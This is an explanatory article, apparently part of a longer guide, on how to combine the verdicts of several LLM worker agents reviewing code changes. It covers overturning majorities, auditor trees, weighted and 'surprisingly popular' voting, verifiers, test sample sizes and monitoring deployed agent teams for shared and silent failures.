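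Unequal costs move the break-even point. Let d be the probability that a lone rejection is right, C_A the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection. Blocking a change that the majority approved pays if

$$d > \frac{C_R}{C_A + C_R}$$

If a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm, d must exceed 4.8 percent. A lone rejection in the running example is right only 2.7 percent of the time, so the approval should stand. A lone approver would have to be right more than 95.2 percent of the time, well above 69 percent, to justify approving a change that the majority rejected.

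To do better than a fixed threshold, the team needs information that separates right dissenters from wrong ones. *Minority Sentinel* uses the record of the discussion to compute 22 features of each split vote, such as how often agents changed position, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by assessing both sides' reasoning. LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, then estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the system overturns the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold.

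The system overturned 48 majority votes and was right about 39 of them, a precision of 81.2 percent. The net gain was 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points. It missed the other 136 correct minority answers.

When GPT-4o instead read the whole discussion and chose the answer, it overturned 164 votes, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. The study concludes that GPT-4o has the same blind spots as the agents. That may be part of the reason, but the judge had some ability to recognise correct dissenters. It was right in 43 percent of the votes it overturned, compared with 25.5 percent for overturning split votes at random. Accuracy still fell because more than half of its reversals were wrong. Unlike the judge, the classifier had learned from labelled examples and acted only above a tuned threshold. Removing GPT-4o's assessments from the classifier lowered its gain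 from 1.71 to 1.43 points, so a model's opinion can be useful even if the model should not decide alone.

The researchers chose the thresholds in a way that overstates the classifier's gain. They soundly trained it on some questions and made predictions for others, but then picked a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions that they scored. The 1.08-point gain from the best single threshold for all six benchmarks has the same problem, because that threshold was also the best of many tried on those predictions. The positive result on every benchmark is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a threshold high enough to leave every vote unchanged would already give a gain of zero. Repeating the analysis with 20 random seeds does not correct for choosing and scoring thresholds on the same predictions. A company would get a more reliable estimate by fixing the threshold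 on one set of past changes and measuring the gain on another.

### Comparing arguments where they diverge

A judge that reads several long arguments may miss the one step that matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system named AgentAuditor to find that step. It works as follows:

1. A program divides each agent's reasoning into short steps.
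2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree, so that agents share a branch for as long as they reason alike.
3. Where the tree divides, a model called the auditor sees the steps that led to that point and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The auditor chooses the best-supported branch, and the process repeats until it reaches an answer.

In one of the study's examples, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and another counted seven people instead of six. Both mistakes are easy to see at the step where they occur but harder to see in a complete, fluent solution.

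Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the number of agents on a branch did not predict whether it was right. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read everything.

The study also reports how often each method keeps a right majority and how often it recovers a right minority. If these shares are k and r, and right minorities make up a fraction m of the cases in which either side is right, the method improves on the vote when

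$$m > \frac{1-k}{1-k+r}$$

The last column of the table gives this break-even fraction. The third method has a model solve the problem again for itself.

| Benchmark and method | Right majorities kept | Right minorities recovered | Break-even fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 4% |
| Grade-school mathematics, ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 61% |
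| Grade-school mathematics, solving again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 40% |
| Competition mathematics, AgentAuditor | 91.7% | 81.8% | 9% |
| Competition mathematics, ordinary judge | 83.3% | 72.7% | 19% |
| Competition mathematics, solving again | 75.0% | 3.6% | 87% |

AgentAuditor is still worth using when correct minority answers are rare, mainly because it seldom overturns a correct majority. The competition figures for correct majorities are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 problems.

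Two further tests on factual questions separate the effect of the tree from that of training. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, majority voting scored 29.8 percent and an ordinary judge 30.5, while AgentAuditor scored 32.3 without training and 34.2 with it. On TriviaQA, majority voting scored 59.9 percent and the judge 58.5, while AgentAuditor scored 60.9 without training and 63.4 with it. Comparing arguments at the point of divergence therefore helped even without training, by 2.5 points over majority voting on MuSiQue and 1.0 on TriviaQA. Training added another 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 2.5 on TriviaQA.

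The trained auditor overturned half of the disputed MuSiQue votes, and only 25.8 percent of those changes produced a right answer. Accuracy still rose because, as the published figures imply, only about 11 percent of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, while about 63 percent replaced one wrong answer with another. The same precision would sharply lower accuracy in code review, where every change that doesn't correct an error creates one.

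When the vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83 percent of cases on MuSiQue and 76 percent on TriviaQA, so better selection cannot fix those errors. The gains from better selection also shrink as the agents improve. On grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B. The study did not test frontier models.

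### Giving better workers more weight

A team can also count some workers' votes more than others'. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that if errors are independent and a question has K options, the best weight for a worker with accuracy p is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

For a yes-or-no question, a worker's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the worker is right. A worker who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so two such workers who agree have combined odds of 16 to 1. A third worker can outvote them only if it is right more than 16 times in 17, or 94.1 percent of the time, so a worker with 90 percent accuracy would still lose. Copies of one model all have the same weight, so with them the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

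Weights are more useful if they depend on the kind of case. A worker with an average overall record may be right about database changes 95 percent of the time, in which case its dissent should prevail only on those changes. The company needs enough past database changes to measure this, since a worker can easily get 19 out of 20 right by luck.

Ai and colleagues estimated accuracy without labelled answers, from how often models agreed. Weighting the votes of four fairly strong models raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 percent on judging which of two responses is better, and from 89.3 to 90.4 percent on general-knowledge questions with four options. Part of the gain probably comes from two-to-two ties, which the ordinary vote broke at random. On the general-knowledge questions for which at least two models chose the same wrong option, weighting also raised accuracy, but only from 17.2 to 24.8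 percent. Estimating accuracy from agreement is risky here because models that make the same mistakes appear more reliable than they are.

A team can weight votes by workers' stated confidence without knowing their track records, but Pitre and colleagues advise against relying on this method. Their agents grew more confident during discussion even when they were wrong.

### Surprisingly popular answers

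*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs neither a track record nor confidence ratings. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual "yes" vote falls short of it, so "no" wins.

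The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent if it were. People who know these figures but not which world they are in will predict a share between 60 and 90 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60 percent, which is lower than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method always selects the best answer given the available evidence, provided the group is large and its members reason in this ideal way.

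Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but 14 percent for general knowledge. Later tests on American football gave mixed results. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that it beat the alternatives among expert participants, while *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* found that it was right on 51.4 percent of games, compared with 53.9 percent for majority voting. Among participants who had shown expertise on a test, it was slightly more accurate than majority voting, at 60.2 percent compared with 59 percent.

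A method designed for crowds is a poor fit for a team of five agents, because one worker's mistake can be enough to block a good change. If the workers predict on average that 95 percent of their colleagues will approve a change, and four of the five do, the method rejects it because the 80 percent approval is lower than predicted.

Ai and colleagues tested a version with teams of four language models. It beat majority voting for 15 of 16 teams at judging which of two responses is better, but for only 4 of 16 at predicting whether mothers would listen to a recorded health message, which also has two possible answers. It beat majority voting for none of the teams on general-knowledge questions with four options. Ties may again explain some of the success on the first task. The researchers calculated the predictions of other agents' votes from the models' past answers instead of asking the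 models, so the test does not show whether agents can make these predictions.

### A veto for specific risks

A company can let one worker block a change without giving every worker that power. If any of five general reviewers could veto a change, the team would reject 67 percent of good ones. A veto limited to one serious risk blocks far fewer good ones. Suppose 1 percent of changes would expose customer data, and a specialist worker catches 90 percent of these and wrongly objects to 2 percent of the rest. Per 1,000 changes, the specialist stops 9 leaks and wrongly blocks about 20 other changes. If the team would otherwise have approved all of these changes, the veto does more good than harm as long as a leak is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a false rejection.

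A specialist who vetoes code should have to point to the line that causes the problem, so that a test or a person can confirm it. The specialist should not be able to use the veto to force approval, since a worker who finds no data leak has no special reason to overrule colleagues who found another fault.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied vetoes among language models that judge other models' output. Such judges usually recognise good answers but often fail to reject bad ones, so the study let a minority of judges block an answer. The judges' leniency still limited this method, because a bad answer passes when too few of them notice the fault. As an alternative, the study measures each judge's bias on labelled cases and corrects for it.

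### Sending split votes to a verifier

The simplest way to protect a correct dissenter is to have someone else settle the dispute. Suppose the three workers in the running example send every split vote to an independent verifier that is right 95 percent of the time. The error rate falls from 10.4 to 3.2 percent. All three workers are wrong in 0.8 percent of cases, and in another 2.4 percent they split and the verifier is wrong. Verification delays the 48 percent of decisions on which the workers split.

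The team also has to wait for all three replies to find every split. If the verifier takes 10 seconds, the average decision takes 23.1 seconds instead of 11.5. If the verifier is a person who needs 10 minutes, the 270 changes an hour from the earlier example would keep about 22 people busy.

Not every split between agents warrants this. The table is based on the assumptions that 10 percent of changes are bad and that a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection.

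| Votes sent to the verifier | Changes delayed | Wrong decisions | Loss per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.4% | 302 |
| One approval, two rejections | 12.5% | 2.4% | 258 |
| Two approvals, one rejection | 35.5% | 11.2% | 136 |
| All splits | 48.0% | 3.2% | 93 |

Checking only the changes that a single worker approves leads to fewer wrong decisions than checking every split vote, and causes about a quarter as many delays. When two workers approve and one rejects, the majority is right 97.3 percent of the time, so a verifier with 95 percent accuracy makes the decision worse on average. But these two-to-one approvals include most of the bad changes that the vote would accept. If false acceptances are especially harmful, these approvals are worth checking even though doing so increases the total number of wrong decisions.

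To save work, a team can start with two workers and escalate only if they disagree. In the example, this delays 32 percent of changes and has an error rate of 5.6 percent. *LLMs as a Jury* describes a similar system in which two models answer first and a panel of four takes over when they disagree. The system matched the full panel's accuracy on every benchmark. The panel took over on 3 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, 11 percent of harder ones, and 60 to 70 percent of the most difficult mathematics and science questions. A company therefore can't estimate its verifiers' workload from easy cases.

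Shared errors make escalation less effective because more of the mistakes are unanimous. With the latent correlation of 0.58, only 31 percent of votes split, and sending all the split votes to the same verifier lowers the error rate from 16.8 to 7.6 percent. In 6.1 percent of cases, all three workers agree on a wrong answer, so the company also needs to sample unanimous votes.

Comparing the agents' reasons may reveal some disagreements that a vote count misses. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a content moderation system that considers both whether at least four of five agents agree and how similar their written justifications are. The system can therefore distinguish agents that agree only on the verdict from agents that also agree on the reasons. The study tested how well these patterns predict disagreement among human moderators, which helps identify contentious cases but not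 necessarily wrong verdicts.

A company could instead let each agent decide when to ask for help, but *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in when they ask, and that neither size nor architecture predicts these differences. Telling models the costs of errors and of escalation, and giving them more time to reason, brought their choices close to the best possible. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions with known costs. A rule based on recorded votes is easier to check, because the company can test it on past changes before using it.

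## Comparing complete designs and testing the one chosen

The table compares six complete designs for the running example. It assumes enough free capacity for every agent to start at once, and a verifier that takes 10 seconds and is right 95 percent of the time. The error rates and mean times come from the earlier formulas for stopping a vote, waiting for slow agents and settling splits.

The last column adds the moderate shared failure described earlier. In 10 percent of cases it misleads the whole team, and each worker is then wrong 80 percent of the time. The verifier has different evidence, so its accuracy doesn't change.

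| Design | Calls per decision | Mean time | 99th percentile | Wrong, independent errors | Wrong, with shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 10.0 s | 46 s | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Three workers, wait for all | 3 | 18.3 s | 57 s | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Five workers, wait for all | 5 | 22.8 s | 62 s | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| Five workers, stop when three agree | 3.6 finished, 5 started | 11.8 s | 44 s | 5.8% | 14.6% |
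| One worker at a time until a lead of two | 2.9 | 29.4 s | 114 s | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Three workers, splits go to the verifier | 3.5 | 23.1 s | 70 s | 3.2% | 8.2% |

A five-worker vote should stop when three workers agree, except in a sample of votes that the company runs to the end for monitoring. Asking one worker at a time uses the fewest calls of the three designs with error rates near 6 percent, so it suits work that nobody is waiting for. Adding the verifier makes the team much more accurate but roughly doubles the mean time compared with stopping early.

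When capacity is limited, the number of calls can matter more than the time each decision takes. Five workers can handle 10.2 changes a minute if the company asks them one at a time, but only 8.3 if it starts all five and cancels the rest when three agree. At nine changes a minute, asking one at a time is the only one of the three designs that can keep up, even though it looks slowest.

### Which rankings survive shared failures

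Shared failures raise every error rate and shrink the gains, but leave the six designs in the same order. Five workers remove 71 percent of a single worker's errors when errors are independent, but only 44 percent with shared failures.

Shared failures change the ranking between adding workers and adding a verifier. With independent errors, a vote among nine workers is wrong in 2.0 percent of cases, which beats three workers with a verifier. With shared failures, the nine workers are wrong in 11.6 percent of cases, and no number of workers can bring this kind of vote below 10 percent. A company that suspects shared failures should therefore pay for a verifier before a sixth worker. At 20 units per false acceptance and one per false rejection, using three workers and a verifier instead of five workers saves 75 units per 1,000 changes with independent errors and 185 with shared failures.

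These figures depend on the verifier's evidence. If the shared failure misleads the verifier too, so that it is also wrong in 80 percent of those cases, the design's error rate rises from 8.2 to 11.8 percent. The verifier also helps less if a shared failure misleads every worker every time, because the workers all agree and the case never goes to the verifier. The error rate is then 12.9 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for five workers.

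The shared failure in the table does not affect the times, the number of calls or the share of split votes, because a team misled in this way splits as often as a normal one. A company therefore cannot detect the failure from these figures and has to check decisions against known answers.

### A vote compared with its best member

The workers in the table are equally accurate. A company whose workers differ in accuracy should compare the vote with its best worker, not the average one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents that read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard statements for a substance. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the vote kept every statement that at least two models reported. A list counted as right only if it matched the official one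 exactly.

| Configuration | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote among the three | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but the best model had no failures. Voting therefore protected against the weakest model without clearly matching the best, as we would expect from the earlier condition for mixing models. If errors are independent, voting with two models as accurate as Gemini and Qwen were here improves on a third model only if the third is right less than about 96 percent of the time.

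In the one failed vote, a server error had removed Gemini's reply, so the other two models had to agree, and Qwen left out a statement. The failure therefore did not come from two models making the same mistake. A company should test what its vote counter does when a reply is missing. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the counter failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

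Nine hand-picked substances are too few to settle how the vote compares with the best model. GPT-5-mini had no failures in 90 runs, but these were ten readings of one page for each substance, so they aren't independent. Nine substances without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 percent on new substances. If the 90 runs were independent, the upper limit would be about 3 percent.

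### The test procedure

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a test in which the team has to beat a single agent on the same tasks under a rule written in advance. Adapted to code review, the procedure is:

1. Write down the smallest improvement that would justify the team's extra cost and delay, and the highest acceptable rate for each type of error.
2. Collect past changes whose quality is known from later bug reports, tests or expert review. Set some aside that nobody uses to choose prompts or thresholds.
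3. Run every design on the same changes, including the best single agent at its normal budget and at the team's.
4. Record each worker's first verdict and its arrival time, any later verdict, the verifier's verdict and the final decision. Count every call, including retries and cancelled ones.
5. Calculate false acceptances, false rejections and the override rate separately.
6. Replay a busy period with changes arriving at their original times, and measure the median and the 99th percentile of the time to a decision.
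7. Have people check a random sample of unanimous decisions as well as split ones.
8. Run the chosen design on live changes without letting it decide anything. Then let it decide for one project before extending it to others.

Good and bad changes need separate samples because bad ones are rare. In an example by Jarmak, 20 of every 1,000 items are clear defects, so a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. The company can instead test equal numbers of good and bad changes. To estimate the overall error rate, it must then weight the results by how common each kind is in real work.

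The test should also confirm that the team worked as a team. Jarmak set up a treatment with helper agents and found that the main agent had never started one in roughly 200 trials. Such a test can't measure whether helpers are useful. In another of Jarmak's experiments, one design received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, which made a task-by-task comparison invalid.

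Step 6 matters because a test that submits one change at a time doesn't include the time changes spend waiting in a queue. In the earlier queueing example, a five-worker vote that took 11.8 seconds on an idle system took about 47 seconds on a busy one. Measuring the 99th percentile of latency takes many decisions, since only three in 300 exceed it, but it doesn't require labels, so the company can use all its traffic.

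### How many cases to test

If a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. No errors in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 changes were bad and none were accepted, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

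Comparing two designs takes more cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number needed. For two designs with error rates e₁ and e₂, tested on separate samples, it becomes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{e_1(1-e_1)+e_2(1-e_2)}{(e_1-e_2)^2}$$

cases per design. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For error rates of 2 and 1 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per design. A shortcut in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, gives nearly the same number.

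Testing both designs on the same cases usually requires fewer cases, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. The numerator then becomes d − (e₁ − e₂)², where d is the share of cases on which exactly one design is wrong.

| Comparison | Error rates | Separate cases, per design | Same cases for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker or three with a verifier | 20.0% and 3.2% | 53 | 47 |
| Three workers or five | 10.4% and 5.8% | 546 | 276 |
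| Two very accurate designs | 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 780 to 2,300 |

The last range depends on how much the two designs' errors overlap. The comparison takes 780 cases if the better design fails only on cases the other also fails, and 2,300 if their errors are unrelated.

To tell a false acceptance rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent, the company needs 2,300 bad changes per design. If 10 percent of its changes are bad, it would have to draw them from 23,000 changes. Few companies have that many labelled changes, so most will only be able to detect larger differences. With 300 separate cases per design and error rates near 10 percent, a test can reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. If the test finds no significant difference, the designs could still differ by several points.

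It would take about a million separate cases per design to distinguish the five-worker vote's 5.8 percent error rate from the lead-of-two rule's 5.9 percent. That comparison is not worth making, so the company should choose between the two by time and cost.

Several things can make a test seem more conclusive than it is:

- **Related cases.** Changes to the same project tend to succeed or fail together. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it first seemed.
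- **Repeated runs.** The American standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Repeats help mainly with the first. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even unlimited repeats could not cut it below 6.6.
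- **Many designs.** Six designs make 15 pairs, and a standard correction for testing them all raises the number of cases needed by about 80 percent. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after such a correction.
- **Labels from AI judges.** Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

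A company can avoid most of the statistical correction for comparing many designs by choosing two comparisons in advance, such as the chosen design against the best single agent and against its closest rival.

### Why unanimous decisions need checking

Medical researchers evaluating a new test sometimes recheck only the patients for whom it disagrees with an older one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts usually advise against this because it gives biased estimates. A company that reviews only split votes has the same problem. If it uses three workers with a verifier and has the shared failures described above, reviewing the splits would reveal errors in 2.4 percent of all cases. The true figure is 8.2 percent, because all three workers agree on the wrong verdict in another 5.8 percent.

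Reviewing 100 unanimous verdicts is enough to reveal the shared failures. With these failures, 11 percent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 1.5 percent when errors are independent.

Real agents can do worse. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On three medical tests, 13.4, 17.7 and 22.3 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a fourth test with expert-level questions, 79 percent were. Different models can also agree on wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, unanimous panels were wrong about 23 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions.

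Wang and colleagues also tried to find the wrong unanimous answers by retrieving evidence against each one and asking the model again. In one version on the first medical test, the model changed about 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12 percent) and 23 of the right ones (3.6 percent). About one in three of the changed answers had therefore been wrong, compared with 13 percent of all the unanimous answers. The method can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it cannot replace a random sample because it missed the other 88 wrong answers.

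The sample should include unanimous rejections. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes two searches for security bugs in which unanimous agents were wrong. In one, three agents misread the byte order in the same specification, and a stronger agent that started afresh caught the mistake. In the other, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw as impractical to exploit, until an agent with a different assignment found a small file that triggered it.

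### Signs of trouble in use

A design that passed its test can get worse when a supplier updates a model or the work changes. The table lists warning signs, several of them from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that recommends tracking each agent's error rate, the messages between agents, cost, and how often people have to step in.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check first |
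|---|---|---|
| Fewer split votes but no fewer errors in the checked sample | Workers share more mistakes | Recent changes to prompts, models and shared documents |
| More minority overrides | A new kind of case that one worker judges better | Accuracy by worker and type of case |
| A sudden rise in one worker's errors | A model update or different inputs | That worker's version and recent inputs |
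| A longer 99th percentile with a steady median | One slow worker, or queues at busy times | Reply times by worker and by hour |
| More calls or tokens per decision | Retry loops, longer answers or harder cases | The most expensive decisions |
| More votes with missing replies | Server errors or a timeout that is too short | How the vote counter handles missing replies |
| More cases passed to people | Less capable agents or harder cases | The single agent's score on recent cases |

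The company needs to know what is normal before it can spot a change. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that practitioners want performance baselines and thresholds that trigger a review, but often lack correct answers to measure against. Some signs of trouble, such as a shift in how often workers disagree, can be measured without correct answers. The three workers in the running example disagree on 48 percent of changes, and chance alone will usually keep the rate between 45 and 51 percent over 1,000 decisions. If a faulty document started to fool every worker on a tenth of changes, the rate would fall to about 43 percent, which should trigger a review. The milder shared failure in the first table would leave the rate at 48 percent, so this measure would not detect it.

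Growing agreement during discussion can also be a bad sign. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents had united behind a wrong answer on 14.2 percent of initially disputed questions after one round and on 23.9 percent after three. A company whose agents discuss should therefore track how often they agree before the discussion and how often they agree only after it.

A company also should not rate its worker agents by how often they agree with the others. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested three ways of doing this on general-knowledge questions. All three ranked the weakest group of agents highest because its members agreed with each other. The study's own method, which accounts for such groups, ranked the agents almost perfectly on those questions but could not recover a ranking on two other benchmarks. Labelled cases are a safer basis for replacing a worker or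 changing its weight.

Automated checks will miss some failures. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system protected by 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. People who looked at the output caught about 70 percent of the system's silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most of them. In the most dangerous cases, the language model had turned an error into fluent, plausible text. The study covered only one system, but reading a few finished decisions each week takes little effort.

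Some changes should trigger a new test even if no warning sign has appeared. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists changes in retrieved documents, tools and workload, as well as events between agents, such as lost messages and conflicting instructions. A new model version should also trigger a test. Each new test should again include the single agent because, as Jarmak warns, a team's rising scores can hide that the single agent has improved faster.
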